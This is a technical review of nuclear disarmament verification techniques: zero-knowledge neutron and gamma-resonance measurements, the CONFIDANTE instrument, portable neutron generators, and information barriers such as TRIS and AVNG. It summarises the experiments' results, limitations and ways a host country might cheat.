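T = Σ (N − N_max)² / (2N_max + N_ref)

over the seven tubes, where N is the final count and N_ref the count that the reference alone produces. For a genuine item, T should average about 7. The P-value is the probability that chance alone would give a genuine item a T at least as large as the one observed.

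| Item | Change from the reference | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid item | None | 6.60 | 0.474 |
| First fake | Pattern reversed from left to right | 453.35 | below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Second and third fakes | One steel cube added or removed | 132.72 and 87.80 | below 10⁻¹⁶ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Fourth fake | One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 0.013 |

The valid item's measurement looked like pure noise, and the first three fakes were clearly different. The fourth was borderline. A test that rejects anything below P = 0.05 would catch it, but a threshold of 0.01 would not. However, the 0.05 threshold would also reject about five in 100 genuine warheads on their first measurement. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated testing for differences of this size.

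Part of the difficulty came from noise that the team could have reduced. In an ideal inspection the variance of each total is N_max, or 1,191. In the experiment it averaged about 2,960, because the team used only ten exposures each to calibrate the tubes and to measure the reference, and both measurements added scatter. The standard deviation was therefore about 54 bubbles instead of 35. Longer calibration would make the aluminium cube easier to detect.

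The experiment is good evidence for the central idea that a preload and a matching object add up to a flat result, while a different object does not. It is weaker evidence that the flat result hides all information about the object. With a standard deviation of 54 bubbles in 1,191, seven tubes are too few to detect a systematic error of a percent or two, and the team's simplified calculation of the preloads introduced errors of up to 2 percent.

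Philippe and colleagues tested only one part of the protocol's defence against cheating. They measured every fake with tubes preloaded for the reference, so the results show how well the method detects a mismatch, but not how well it guards against a host that prepares tubes to suit its fakes and hopes the two are paired. They tested the items in only one orientation and at one neutron energy, and the row of seven tubes recorded a line rather than a two-dimensional image. The cubes contained no uranium or plutonium, which would multiply neutrons through fission as well as block them. The team lists higher counts, other energies and nuclear materials as further work.

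To reach 32,000 bubbles per tube with this equipment, at 120 per exposure, the host would need about 270 exposures, or 18 hours of beam time, for one item at one angle. Counting bubbles from photographs limits the number per exposure, so a better counting method would help, but a stronger source wouldn't help much by itself.

### Sandia's null test

Scientists at Sandia National Laboratories, which had earlier developed conventional attribute and template systems, reviewed the protocol in 2014. Sandia National Laboratories (2015) considered the inspector's last-minute choice of preloads and equipment a potentially valuable part of any verification regime. However, Marleau and Krentz-Wee (2017), in *Investigation into Practical Implementations of a Zero Knowledge Protocol*, object that a measurement uses up the preload, so nobody can keep the template under seal from one inspection to the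 next. They add that a preloaded tube physically contains the secret, so the host would have to keep the inspector away from the instrument just when she most needs to check it.

Marleau and Krentz-Wee first asked whether the host could show the inspector the preloaded counts in random order, without their positions. In their simulation, a camera with 1,600 pixels recorded neutrons from an object shaped like a hollow rectangle. Even without positions, about 230 pixels stood out above the background, which revealed the object's apparent size and the strength of its radiation. They advised against the idea. They also rejected a scheme in which two cameras record two objects and one image is subtracted from the other, partly because the noise in the difference still carries information.

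Their third idea became CONFIDANTE, an instrument that uses the neutrons plutonium emits by itself, so it needs no beam. It also needs no preload. A small detector sits at the centre of a rotating plastic cylinder with holes cut into its wall. One half of the cylinder has holes exactly where the opposite half has plastic. The host places the reference on one side of the cylinder and the item under test on the other.

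Suppose each object would send S neutrons per second to the detector through an open hole. Let m be 1 when the mask is open towards the first object and 0 when it is closed. The mask is then closed or open the other way round towards the second object, so the total rate is

S·m + S·(1 − m) = S

at every angle of the cylinder. Plastic doesn't stop every neutron, but if a fraction t gets through the closed parts, the total is S(1 + t), which is still constant. The same cancellation works for each pair of corresponding points in two large objects. If the objects differ, the rate rises and falls as the mask turns.

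The inspector can therefore watch the count rate throughout the measurement. She can also place a small neutron source of her own beside the objects and check that the instrument locates it, which would show that the detector is working and the data are live. The host prepares no secret tubes, so it cannot cheat through a lucky pairing. A fake placed opposite a genuine reference could pass only if noise hid the difference or the fake resembled the reference closely enough.

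Marleau and Krentz-Wee built a prototype and first tested it with two small sources of californium-252, an isotope that emits neutrons. They measured how far the variance of the counts exceeded the mean, as a fraction of the mean. This value would be zero for pure noise. One source alone gave 5.31. Two sources on exactly opposite sides gave 0.233 after 22 hours, and a pair 2.5 degrees out of line gave 0.555. The cancellation was strong but incomplete, since 0.233 is many times its stated error of 0.013. The two sources matched in strength only to within 5 percent, which may explain part of the remainder. The result for the misaligned pair matters to an honest host because it shows that a small error in placement can make identical objects look different.

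Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster (2018), in *Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE*, describe a later test at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with two hemispherical shells of plutonium dioxide. They placed the shells in matching positions on opposite sides of the cylinder. The counts were consistent with a constant rate (P = 0.172), and an attempt to reconstruct an image produced only noise. When they turned one shell by 90 degrees, P fell below 0.01 and the shells failed the test. The reconstructed image then showed where the two objects differed, so a failed test can reveal design information, as it can in the Princeton protocol. The parties could prevent this by not recording the mask's angle, which the pass-or-fail test doesn't need.

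The paper's measuring times, 25 hours for the match and 15 hours for the mismatch, are hard to reconcile with its other figures. At the reported rate of 0.8 neutrons per second, 25 hours would produce about 200 counts for each degree of rotation, but the paper reports an average of 15.9, which corresponds to about two hours. If the P-values come from two hours of data, the test could have missed small differences that a longer measurement would detect. Turning a shell on its side is also a large change, and the experiment didn't include a fake designed to resemble the original.

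Later work at Sandia simplified the instrument and examined its weak points. In *Sensitivity Studies for CONFIDANTE*, Krentz-Wee and Marleau studied the effect of misaligned objects. In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Krentz-Wee used a spherical mask and simple electronics that raise an alarm whenever the count at any mask position falls outside fixed limits.

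CONFIDANTE still needs a trusted warhead, but not necessarily at the start. Marleau and colleagues point out that once one item in a chain of matches has also matched a trusted warhead, inspectors can be confident in all the others, including those compared earlier. The two sides could begin comparing and dismantling warheads before agreeing on a reference, provided they kept at least one of the matched items under seal.

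## Resonance methods that hide the measurement behind a secret foil

The Princeton test is good at comparing the amount of heavy metal in the beam, but fast neutrons scatter from plutonium and uranium in almost the same way. Hecla and Danagoulian (2017) warn in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* that a host might therefore replace a plutonium pit with depleted uranium, or with plutonium from a power reactor, and still pass. Princeton's side detectors are meant to catch such fakes. Physicists at MIT chose a different kind of beam, which each isotope absorbs at its own energies.

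### Energies that belong to one isotope

A nucleus can only have certain energies, and these levels differ from isotope to isotope. When an incoming particle brings just enough energy to lift the nucleus to one of its levels, absorption becomes far more likely. Physicists express this likelihood as a cross section, σ, the effective target area of a nucleus. Multiplying σ by the number of nuclei per unit volume gives the attenuation coefficient μ. Near a resonance at energy E_r, the cross section follows the Breit-Wigner formula, which in simplified form is

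σ(E) ∝ 1 / [(E − E_r)² + (Γ/2)²]

where Γ is the width of the resonance. Absorption is strongest at E_r and falls to half at a distance of Γ/2. Ten widths away, it is 400 times weaker.

For gamma rays, the useful resonances of heavy isotopes lie at around 2 MeV. Their natural width is only about a hundredth of an electronvolt (eV, a thousandth of a keV), but the thermal motion of the nuclei broadens them to about 1 eV. For neutrons, the useful resonances lie between about 1 and 100 eV, so the neutrons must be very slow. A host can replace plutonium with another metal of matching density and thickness, but the substitute will absorb at different energies.

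A nucleus that has absorbed a gamma ray in this way soon emits another, in any direction. MIT's first method depends on this process, called nuclear resonance fluorescence.

### A gamma beam and a foil

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016) proposed this method in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018) tested it in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*. A measurement has five steps.

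1. An accelerator fires electrons into a metal target, which gives off gamma rays with a continuous range of energies.
2. The beam passes through the item. Each isotope absorbs photons at its resonance energies and cuts narrow notches into the spectrum. The more of the isotope there is in the way, the deeper the notches.
3. The beam then strikes the encrypting foil, which contains the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. Nuclei in the foil absorb some of the remaining photons at the resonance energies and re-emit them.
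4. Germanium detectors to the side of the beam record the re-emitted photons as peaks in a spectrum. Thick shielding prevents them from seeing the item directly.
5. The parties replace the item with the reference, keep the same foil and repeat the measurement. If the peaks differ by more than an agreed amount, the item fails.

The foil hides the result and also makes the measurement possible. A germanium detector blurs energies by about 1 keV, so a notch 1 eV wide would lower its reading by only about one part in a thousand, even if the item had absorbed every photon there. The foil's resonances respond only to photons inside the notch, so the foil gives off a much weaker signal if the item has removed most of them.

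The host designs the foil, but the inspector can check that it is useful. Each isotope in the foil produces its own peaks, so she would notice if a foil for testing plutonium contained no plutonium. The parties can keep the foil in joint custody between the two measurements so that nobody alters it.

The detectors don't form an image. Each reading is an average over all the rays that cross the item, which Fichtlscherer and colleagues call the Single Pixel X-Ray Transform:

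K = average of e^(−P) over all rays

where P is the sum of μx along a ray. Suppose half the rays get through with 90 percent of their intensity and the other half with 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, the same as for a uniform plate that halves every ray. But the first object has about 1.7 times as much absorbing material in the beam, so the inspector can't work out the mass from one reading.

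This ambiguity also makes it easier for a host to cheat, because many different objects share the same reading. The inspector therefore picks orientations at random, and a fake has to match the reference in all of them. In simulations that MIT News reported in 2016, two 21-second measurements were enough to expose a standard set of fakes. More orientations also give the inspector more data about a genuine warhead, and Fichtlscherer and colleagues have studied how she might reconstruct an object from many readings. The host can limit this risk by using a different foil for each orientation.

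### Two unknowns in one equation

Vavrek and colleagues give a formula for the height of each peak. For a flat item made of one isotope, and at a single resonance energy, it simplifies to

n = C · e^(−μD) · (1 − e^(−νX))

where n is the count rate, D the thickness of the item and X the thickness of the foil. The constant C covers the strength of the beam and the efficiency of the detectors, and ν is the foil's effective attenuation coefficient. The first factor after C is the fraction of photons that survive the item. The second is the fraction of those that the foil absorbs.

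Say the inspector knows everything except D and X, and measures n/C = 0.2. The item could be letting through 40 percent of the photons and the foil absorbing half of those, or the item could be letting through 25 percent and the foil absorbing 80 percent. She can calculate only an upper limit on the item's thickness. The foil can absorb at most all the photons that reach it, so the item must let through at least 20 percent, which means that μD is at most 1.6.

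The foil drops out when she compares two items measured with the same one:

n_item / n_reference = e^(μ(D_reference − D_item))

A genuine item gives a ratio of 1 with any foil. If the host has removed some of the isotope, more photons reach the foil and the ratio rises. The inspector can then work out how much is missing, just as totals of 102 and 98 reveal a difference of two marbles. If an empty container replaced the item, the ratio would reveal μD_reference itself, so an honest host must never let the inspector measure the foil with nothing in front of it.

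Kemp and colleagues describe the masked spectrum as a provably secure hash, which in cryptography is a value that lets people compare two pieces of data without recovering either. They say their system can validate an object without revealing its structure or composition. But Vavrek and colleagues say the method is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the masked spectra and not only a pass or a fail. She could have generated the flat totals in the Princeton protocol without inspecting a warhead, but not these spectra, which depend on the warhead and the foil.

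One peak gives the inspector one equation with two unknowns, but a spectrum contains several peaks. Vavrek and colleagues accept that she might be able to combine them to solve for the thickness, and they suggest placing additional secret plates in the beam to prevent this.

The method's main advantage over an information barrier is that the foil masks the measurement before the radiation reaches any electronics, so the host does not have to trust a computer with its secret. The inspector still has to trust the detectors, since a host could try to rig them to show a match.

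### Depleted uranium against lead

Vavrek and colleagues ran their test with an electron accelerator at MIT. Their first reference consisted of depleted uranium plates, totalling 3.18 millimetres in thickness, between two layers of polyethylene that represented high explosive. In the fake, 5.29 millimetres of lead replaced the uranium. Its mass of heavy metal per square centimetre matched the reference to within 1 percent, so an ordinary radiograph would probably have missed the substitution. The team also built a second reference with twice as much uranium, and two fakes of it. In one, lead replaced all of the uranium, and the other kept half of the uranium.

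The encrypting foil was made of 3.18 millimetres of depleted uranium and 63.5 millimetres of aluminium. Three detectors were placed about 45 centimetres from the foil, behind a lead filter that removed most of the low-energy photons. Each object took about an hour to measure.

For each object, the team added up the count rates in six uranium-238 peaks to get a total, T. It then expressed the difference from the reference in standard deviations:

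(T_item − T_reference) / √(δT_item² + δT_reference²)

where δT is the uncertainty in each total. Replacing all the uranium with lead raised T from 87.9 to 140.8 in the first comparison, a difference of 7.9 standard deviations. A repeat gave 9.8, and the thicker pair gave 10.7. The fake with half its uranium differed by 4.6. To imitate a genuine candidate, the team measured the first reference again the next day and found a difference of 1.7.

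An alarm threshold of three standard deviations would have sorted all of these correctly, but a threshold of five, which almost never rejects a genuine warhead by chance, would have let the half-lead fake pass.

The result for the genuine candidate is less reassuring than it looks. T rose by 13 percent even though the object was the same, which Vavrek and colleagues attribute mainly to day-to-day changes in the beam. With four times as much data, the same rise would be about 3.5 standard deviations and would set off a false alarm.

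Drift may also have affected the half-lead result. The aluminium peak should have been the same for the fake and the reference, but it was 23 percent higher for the fake. That difference was only 1.9 standard deviations, so it could be due to chance. Vavrek and colleagues expect a modern accelerator to be steadier than their ageing machine. They left testing a geometric hoax for future work.

### Time and cost for a real warhead

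Real warheads would be much harder to measure. The two references had about 11 and 17 grams of material per square centimetre in the beam, while published models of warheads range from about 50 to 200. The strongest resonances of uranium-235 and plutonium-239 are also two to five times less intense than those of uranium-238. Measuring a real warhead with the equipment at MIT would take several orders of magnitude longer.

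Vavrek and colleagues propose a dedicated facility with 200 times the beam current and 30 detectors instead of three, at a cost of about $5 million. It would detect, at five standard deviations, a fake in which lead replaces all the weapon-grade material. Each object would take 15 to 20 minutes per orientation for a thick warhead containing weapon-grade and depleted uranium, and about five hours per orientation for the worst case, a thick warhead with plutonium and depleted uranium. In the worst case, comparing an item with the reference in three orientations would take about 30 hours.

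These figures assume that the detectors are always ready for the next photon. For a more compact plutonium warhead, the projected counting time is about a minute and a half. But the paper estimates that at full current the detectors would be unable to register new photons about 90 percent of the time, which would lengthen the measurement to nearly 15 minutes. Faster detectors or more of them would shorten the measurement, and adding detectors would also reduce the radiation dose to the warhead.

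### Timing slow neutrons

Neutron resonances allow a more direct measurement, because slow neutrons reveal their energy by their speed. A source releases neutrons in short pulses, and a detector at a distance d records when each one arrives. A neutron of mass m that takes a time t has the energy

E = ½ m (d/t)²

Over 15 metres, a 1-eV neutron takes about 1.1 milliseconds and a 100-eV neutron about a tenth of that, so the detector can record the notches directly, without a foil to re-emit anything. The host still needs secret material in the beam to hide the depth of the item's own notches.

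Hecla and Danagoulian's 2017 design, which they tested only in simulations, uses a mask that is thin where the pit is thick and thick where the pit is thin. Every ray crosses the same total amount of plutonium, so the inspector's camera records the same image as for a flat plate. They claim that this is zero-knowledge. The idea is similar to Princeton's preload. But the host has to build a mask that fits the pit and align the two, and Fichtlscherer and colleagues note that such masks are sensitive to misalignment.

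Engel and Danagoulian (2019) simplified the design in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*. They replaced the camera with a single detector and the fitted mask with a stack of flat plates, which serves as the encrypting foil. The inspector first compares the item with the reference in one orientation. If they match, the parties turn both objects to a new random angle and repeat the comparison with a different foil. The new foil adds an unknown for each equation the inspector gains from a new angle.

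The experiment used an accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. Pulses of electrons struck a tantalum target 25 times a second and produced fast neutrons, which a slab of polyethylene slowed down. The detector, a piece of glass containing lithium-6, stood about 15 metres away.

Since the researchers had no plutonium, they used molybdenum to represent plutonium-239 and tungsten to represent plutonium-240. The reference was a cylinder 50.8 millimetres across and 30 millimetres long. It had 27 millimetres of molybdenum and 3 millimetres of tungsten, to imitate weapon-grade plutonium, which is more than 90 percent plutonium-239. There were two isotopic hoaxes, one with 50 percent molybdenum and the other with 10 percent. A geometric hoax had the same layers as the reference but was shaped like a box.

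The foil consisted of three plates of each metal at 0 degrees, two of tungsten and one of molybdenum at 45 degrees, and one of each at 90 degrees. Each measurement lasted about five minutes. The researchers then compared the counts c₀ and c₁ for the two objects in some 1,200 energy intervals:

χ² = Σ (c₀ − c₁)² / (c₀ + c₁)

For identical objects, each interval should contribute about 1 to the sum.

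| Object | Angle | χ² | Expected for a match | P | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% molybdenum | 0° | 5,491 | 1,198 | 0.00 | Rejected |
| 10% molybdenum | 0° | 10,957 | 1,175 | 0.00 | Rejected |
| Box | 0° | 1,196 | 1,216 | 0.42 | Accepted |
| Box | 45° | 1,532 | 1,225 | 0.00 | Rejected |
| Box | 90° | 1,823 | 1,245 | 0.00 | Rejected |
| Genuine item | 0° | 1,140 | 1,218 | 0.94 | Accepted |
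| Genuine item | 45° | 1,124 | 1,224 | 0.98 | Accepted |
| Genuine item | 90° | 1,234 | 1,245 | 0.58 | Accepted |

The box was designed to pass at 0 degrees, where the beam, which was narrower than either object, met the same thickness of each metal in both. Turning the box revealed the difference. Rotation would not distinguish two hollow spheres with equally thick walls but different radii, since a sphere looks the same from every side. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspector should also shift the objects sideways or turn them about a random point.

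The genuine item matched the reference even though the researchers removed and replaced the objects and plates between measurements and once had to restart the accelerator. They also counted the incoming neutrons with a separate instrument in front of the target and scaled the results accordingly, which protected against drift. The comparison of gamma peaks lacked this protection.

The isotopic result is weaker evidence than the large χ² values suggest. Molybdenum and tungsten are different elements, and tungsten is nearly twice as dense, so a much simpler measurement could also have told these objects apart. The experiment shows the instrument can resolve resonances and compare them reliably, but it didn't test the substitution that worries inspectors most, which is replacing one plutonium isotope with another of almost the same density.

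### What the plates hide, and what they cost

The experiment tested how well the method detects fakes. To assess its secrecy, Engel and Danagoulian relied on calculations and simulations. They considered a hollow pit of 3.4 kilograms, based on published estimates of the Soviet warhead on the *Slava*, behind a foil containing 1.8 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium. The foil would be a stack of plates 6 centimetres deep.

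From the depth of the notches, the inspector could work out that the beam had crossed 6.86 centimetres of plutonium in total. The pit's mass could then be anywhere from zero, if all the plutonium were in the foil, to 45 kilograms, if the foil contained none and a hollow pit filled its 20-centimetre box. A bare sphere of plutonium becomes critical, meaning it can sustain a chain reaction, at about 10 kilograms, so this range is too wide to be useful to her. In the simulations, pits with 75 to 98 percent plutonium-239 also produced indistinguishable spectra when the host adjusted the foil to compensate.

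Engel and Danagoulian do not claim that the method is zero-knowledge. They aim to protect most of the useful information, and even an upper limit can reveal something. A solid sphere of 3.4 kilograms would be about 7.6 centimetres across, which is more than the 6.86 centimetres in the beam, so the inspector might conclude that the pit is hollow. The host could prevent this with a foil of 6.8 centimetres, but the measurement would take about 10 percent longer.

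Masking also makes fakes harder to detect. Only about an eighth of the plutonium in the simulated beam belonged to the pit, so a change in the pit changes the total much less. The parties must allow for harmless differences between genuine pits. As plutonium ages, some of it turns into americium, but the simulations suggest that an age difference of up to ten years would not cause a false alarm. Manufacturing tolerances are secret, so only the weapon laboratories can say whether manufacturing differences would cause one.

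The neutron method is also limited to bare pits. Slow neutrons travel on average about 1.8 centimetres through a typical high explosive, and Engel and Danagoulian estimate that the explosive in the Soviet warhead would weaken the beam by a factor of about 1,000. The host would therefore have to take the warhead apart first, out of the inspector's sight, and a chain of custody would have to link the pit to that warhead. Gamma rays of 2 MeV can get through an assembled weapon, although the measurement may take hours.

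### Portable neutron generators

The accelerator at Rensselaer is a large fixed facility, and inspectors may need to work where the warheads are. In *Feasibility study of a compact Neutron Resonance Transmission Analysis instrument* (2019), Engel, Klein and Danagoulian simulated a much smaller system built around a deuterium-tritium generator, the type of source the Princeton group used. Klein, Naqvi and colleagues (2020) then built one and described it in *Neutron Resonance Transmission Analysis with a Compact Deuterium-Tritium Neutron Generator*.

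A portable generator produces fewer neutrons than a large accelerator, so the detector has to stand closer. Klein and colleagues placed it 2.6 metres away. On such a short path, the length of the pulse limits how precisely the instrument can measure energy:

ΔE/E = 2 √[(Δt/t)² + (Δd/d)²]

where Δt and Δd are the uncertainties in the flight time and distance. A 50-eV neutron covers the path in about 26 microseconds, and the moment of its release was uncertain by 1.4 microseconds. The resulting uncertainty in its energy was 5.3 eV. At 1 eV, the flight takes about 185 microseconds and the uncertainty was only 0.02 eV. The generator fired every 200 microseconds, so neutrons much slower than this would have arrived after the next pulse and passed for fast ones. A sheet of cadmium absorbed them.

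The instrument recorded distinct notches for silver, cadmium, tungsten, indium and depleted uranium within tens of minutes. But with no target in the beam, the detector registered fewer than 200 events per second, compared with about 2,700 neutrons per second at the Rensselaer accelerator. At those rates, a comparison that took five minutes at the accelerator would take more than an hour with the generator, and it would separate the resonances less clearly.

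Zalavadia, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system on samples closer to weapon materials in *Isotopic Measurements of SNM using a Portable Neutron Resonance Transmission System*. (SNM is special nuclear material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.) Their generator had a higher output and a pulse less than half as long. A layer of lead around it increased the number of usable neutrons by nearly half, because fast neutrons can knock more neutrons out of lead nuclei. The flight path was only 2 metres.

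The team measured depleted uranium, a 103-gram foil of highly enriched uranium, and reactor-grade plutonium. Each test took one hour with the sample in the beam and one without. Notches appeared at the expected energies, including 6.7, 20.8 and 36.7 eV for uranium-238; 1.1, 3.6 and 8.8 eV for uranium-235; and 7.8 eV for plutonium-239. These results are direct evidence that a portable instrument can distinguish isotopes of the same element, which the test with molybdenum and tungsten could not provide.

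The team then fitted the spectra to estimate the samples' composition. They estimated that the enriched uranium was 94.6 ± 4.8 percent uranium-235, and the true value was 93.2. For the plutonium, they estimated 77.0 ± 5.7 percent plutonium-239 and 23.0 ± 1.4 percent plutonium-240, and the true values were 80.7 and 18.5. The plutonium-240 error was more than three times the stated uncertainty, but the estimate still clearly distinguishes this material from weapon-grade plutonium, which contains about 6 percent plutonium-240. The fit also underestimated the mass of the enriched uranium by about 25 percent.

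Such errors would be serious in an attribute test with a mass threshold but matter less in a template comparison, where an error that affects the item and the reference equally cancels out. Zalavadia and colleagues measured the composition with no encrypting foil in the beam, so their results also show what an honest host would need to hide. Kowitt and colleagues have since built an analog circuit that lets the inspector see only the counts in chosen resonance windows.

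Adding a foil to the portable system would slow its measurements, because the 6.86 centimetres of plutonium in Engel and Danagoulian's calculation would let through only about a fifth of the neutrons on average. Zalavadia and colleagues want a generator with higher output and shorter pulses, and plan to test objects that resemble weapon components more closely. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that a compact source could also work with preloaded detectors that contain no electronics, like Princeton's, which might make the resonance method fully zero-knowledge.

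## Information barriers and trust in the measuring equipment

A preload or a foil protects the host's secret, but the inspector still depends on the measuring equipment. Glaser and colleagues describe two checks that such equipment must pass. In certification, the host makes sure that the equipment will not reveal classified information. In authentication, the inspector makes sure that it works as designed and that the displayed results come from a real measurement.

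An information barrier must keep the host's data secret and still give the inspector a result that is easy to believe. These requirements conflict. After a measurement, the inspector would like to open the instrument and look at the raw data, which the host cannot allow. The host would like to keep the instrument on its own premises, where it would have time to tamper with it. Meeting only one requirement would be simple, since a green lamp wired straight to a battery would leak nothing and a spectrometer with an open screen would be easy to believe.

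The parties also have to decide who supplies the measuring equipment. Under earlier arms treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. In *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001) argue that protecting classified information matters more than the inspector's confidence, so the host must supply the equipment for measuring warheads. The inspector then has to authenticate equipment that the host built.

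### Two computers in a steel can

Sandia National Laboratories developed Seager and colleagues' template system, TRIS, between 1999 and 2001. Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles warheads, had been using an earlier Sandia instrument since 1994 to confirm the identity of pits in closed containers. Sandia showed a version for arms control in 1997, but it ran on a laptop, which an inspector can't easily examine.

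TRIS replaced the laptop with two identical simple computers in a welded stainless steel can. The "red" computer receives the secret gamma spectrum, and the "black" computer runs the keypad and display. A steel plate about a centimetre thick separates them, and they communicate by flashes of light through pinholes in the plate. Once a measurement begins, they can exchange only whole-number codes for fixed messages such as a pass or a fail, so no single fault can put the spectrum on the display.

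The red computer sorts the gamma rays into 17 broad energy groups and compares them with the template. It divides each squared difference by its expected variance and averages the results over the groups. Chance alone would give an average of about 1, and the item passes if the average is below 4. The expected variance includes an allowance for harmless differences between genuine items. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager, 2007) lists an allowance of 1 percent around the 186-keV line of uranium-235, but 20 percent around an americium-241 line that varies with the age of the plutonium.

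The inspector can check the can, the software and the template. To check the can, she uses a scanner that induces electric currents in the steel and maps how they flow, which takes about ten minutes. The metal in the welds crystallises in a random pattern, so the map identifies the can, and it also shows holes that someone has drilled and repaired. To check the software, she types in a number she chooses, and each computer calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from that number and its stored programs. She compares the results with those from an identical machine that she trusts. To protect the template, the red computer signs it digitally with a key made from two random numbers, one from each party, and the key disappears when the power goes off.

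A weakness of the software check is that the suspect machine calculates its own fingerprint. A rigged computer with hidden memory could keep a clean copy of the programs to pass the check and run different ones during the inspection. The check's reliability therefore depends on how well the inspector knows the hardware.

Sandia's own engineers later found gaps in that knowledge. In *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System*, Merkle, Weber and colleagues (2010) report that the original software check did not cover the data in one programmable chip. They wrote their own routine to read the chip's contents, since the manufacturer's software would have been hard to authenticate. The commercial unit that digitised the detector's pulses also sat outside the sealed can, so they moved it inside. To inspect the can faster, they tried heating its surface with a flash and filming it with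 a thermal camera. This took seconds but missed the smallest of the repaired holes. In *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024) describe a version with the red and black computers in separate enclosures and the circuit boards turned so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

### The demonstration at Sarov

AVNG, the Russian attribute system, faced a harder test of trust in June 2009 because its audience was American. The United States had paid for the system and helped specify it. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) describes three days of measurements on plutonium sources of known mass and composition.

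The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area and spoke to the operators by telephone. Each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's work. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at the camera at particular moments, and to show on camera an unpredictable object, such as an airline baggage tag, that the observers handed over each morning. The observers also chose which source the operators would measure next.

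AVNG had two modes. In secure mode, it showed only red and green lights for the three attributes. In open mode, which worked only with containers marked as unclassified by grooves in their sides, a monitor also showed the detailed data. Observers could see in open mode that the system measured correctly, but this check was useful only if the system worked the same way in secure mode. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues (2010), in *AVNG Authentication Features*, explain that the designers used two computers for this reason. The control computer received the signal that showed which kind of container was inside. The measurement computer could send data to the control computer but could not receive any, so it could not treat a classified item differently.

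AVNG's lights showed the correct results for a 3.5-kilogram source of weapon-grade plutonium, which passed all three tests, and for 1-kilogram sources and an imitation source without plutonium. The system also shut down as designed when the operators opened a door, pressed the emergency stop or cut the power during a run.

The demonstration was less thorough in secure mode, for which Kondratov and colleagues describe only one assay. The operators filled in the groove on a container of 1 kilogram of plutonium with a high share of plutonium-240. This source should fail the tests for mass and isotopic ratio, so the result is some evidence that the system does not always show green in secure mode. But the operators knew what was in the container, and a host with a hidden switch would have left it off. The operators also had a 2-kilogram source with an isotopic ratio of 0.10, exactly at both thresholds,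 but it does not appear among the assays. Thron and colleagues accept that authentication will generally not give absolute confidence and has to rely on many layers of smaller assurances.

AVNG measured no classified items at Sarov. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* describes an earlier demonstration in which American experts measured a classified plutonium item for a Russian delegation, to show that they could determine its attributes without releasing anything sensitive. That demonstration is good evidence that a host can become comfortable with a barrier it built itself, but a visitor who sees only the lights learns much less about whether to believe them.

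### Britain and Norway build one together

The United Kingdom and Norway began jointly developing an information barrier in 2007, according to the Norwegian research institute NORSAR (2012). Norway has no nuclear weapons, so Britain had both a military reason and a legal one, under the NPT, to keep warhead data from its partner. The UK government says the team used cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that is not a weapon fuel, to avoid proliferation problems.

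The project produced two devices, according to *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019). The first confirmed the presence of cobalt-60, and the second was designed to determine the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. The partners published the circuit diagrams and software of the second device, which runs on a small 8-bit processor. By comparison, one American attribute system of the 2000s used a computer running Windows XP.

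Cobalt-60 is an easy target because it has two strong, widely separated gamma lines, while plutonium has many lines close together. The first device showed that the two countries could agree on a design and build it, but it was therefore not a demanding test of the measurement. The Princeton paper in the INMM proceedings cites the project as evidence that strong barriers are possible, but questions whether any electronic barrier would convince a truly sceptical host and inspector.

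Kütt and Glaser write that, after about thirty years of research, no one has demonstrated an information barrier that a host would allow near a classified item and that would also give the inspector high confidence in the result.

### Why nobody can fully inspect a modern chip

A modern chip has millions or billions of transistors. Kowitt and colleagues put the size of the parts in a typical barrier at around 50 nanometres, far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. An inspector can test the chip with inputs she thinks of, but a hidden function may respond only to an input she never tries.

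A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip. The host could insert one while designing or making the chip, or while assembling or shipping the instrument. The Princeton paper describes some of these stages as manageable. If both sides agree on the design down to individual transistors, they can look for extra circuits. If the inspector keeps one of ten circuits at random and takes the other nine apart, a host that swaps circuits during assembly or shipping runs a high risk of being caught.

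Changes during manufacture are harder to find. A Trojan could be triggered by temperature or by the ageing of transistors, and the inspector may never recreate those conditions. Researchers have also shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a transistor by changing only its dopants, the traces of other elements that determine how silicon conducts. The wiring and layout stay the same, so inspecting them does not reveal the sabotage.

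Once an electronic barrier has measured a classified item, the host generally won't let the inspector examine the barrier again, since it may still hold secret data. A Trojan that acts only during the real measurement could therefore go undetected, even if the inspector tested the barrier beforehand. Princeton's bubble tubes avoid this problem because the inspector can examine them after use.

*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* builds on the red and black sides of TRIS and proposes that the hardware and its built-in software come from separate sources. Splitting the work between the parties in this way may help, because a cheat who controls only one of them would have more trouble making a hidden circuit and a hidden instruction work together. Someone would still have to establish what the chips contain.

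### A processor older than the problem

Kütt and Glaser's information barrier runs on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s with a MOS 6502 processor designed in the 1970s. They chose old hardware because nobody making the chip at the time could have planned to defeat a warhead inspection whose software did not yet exist. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors, so inspectors have a reference to compare it with.

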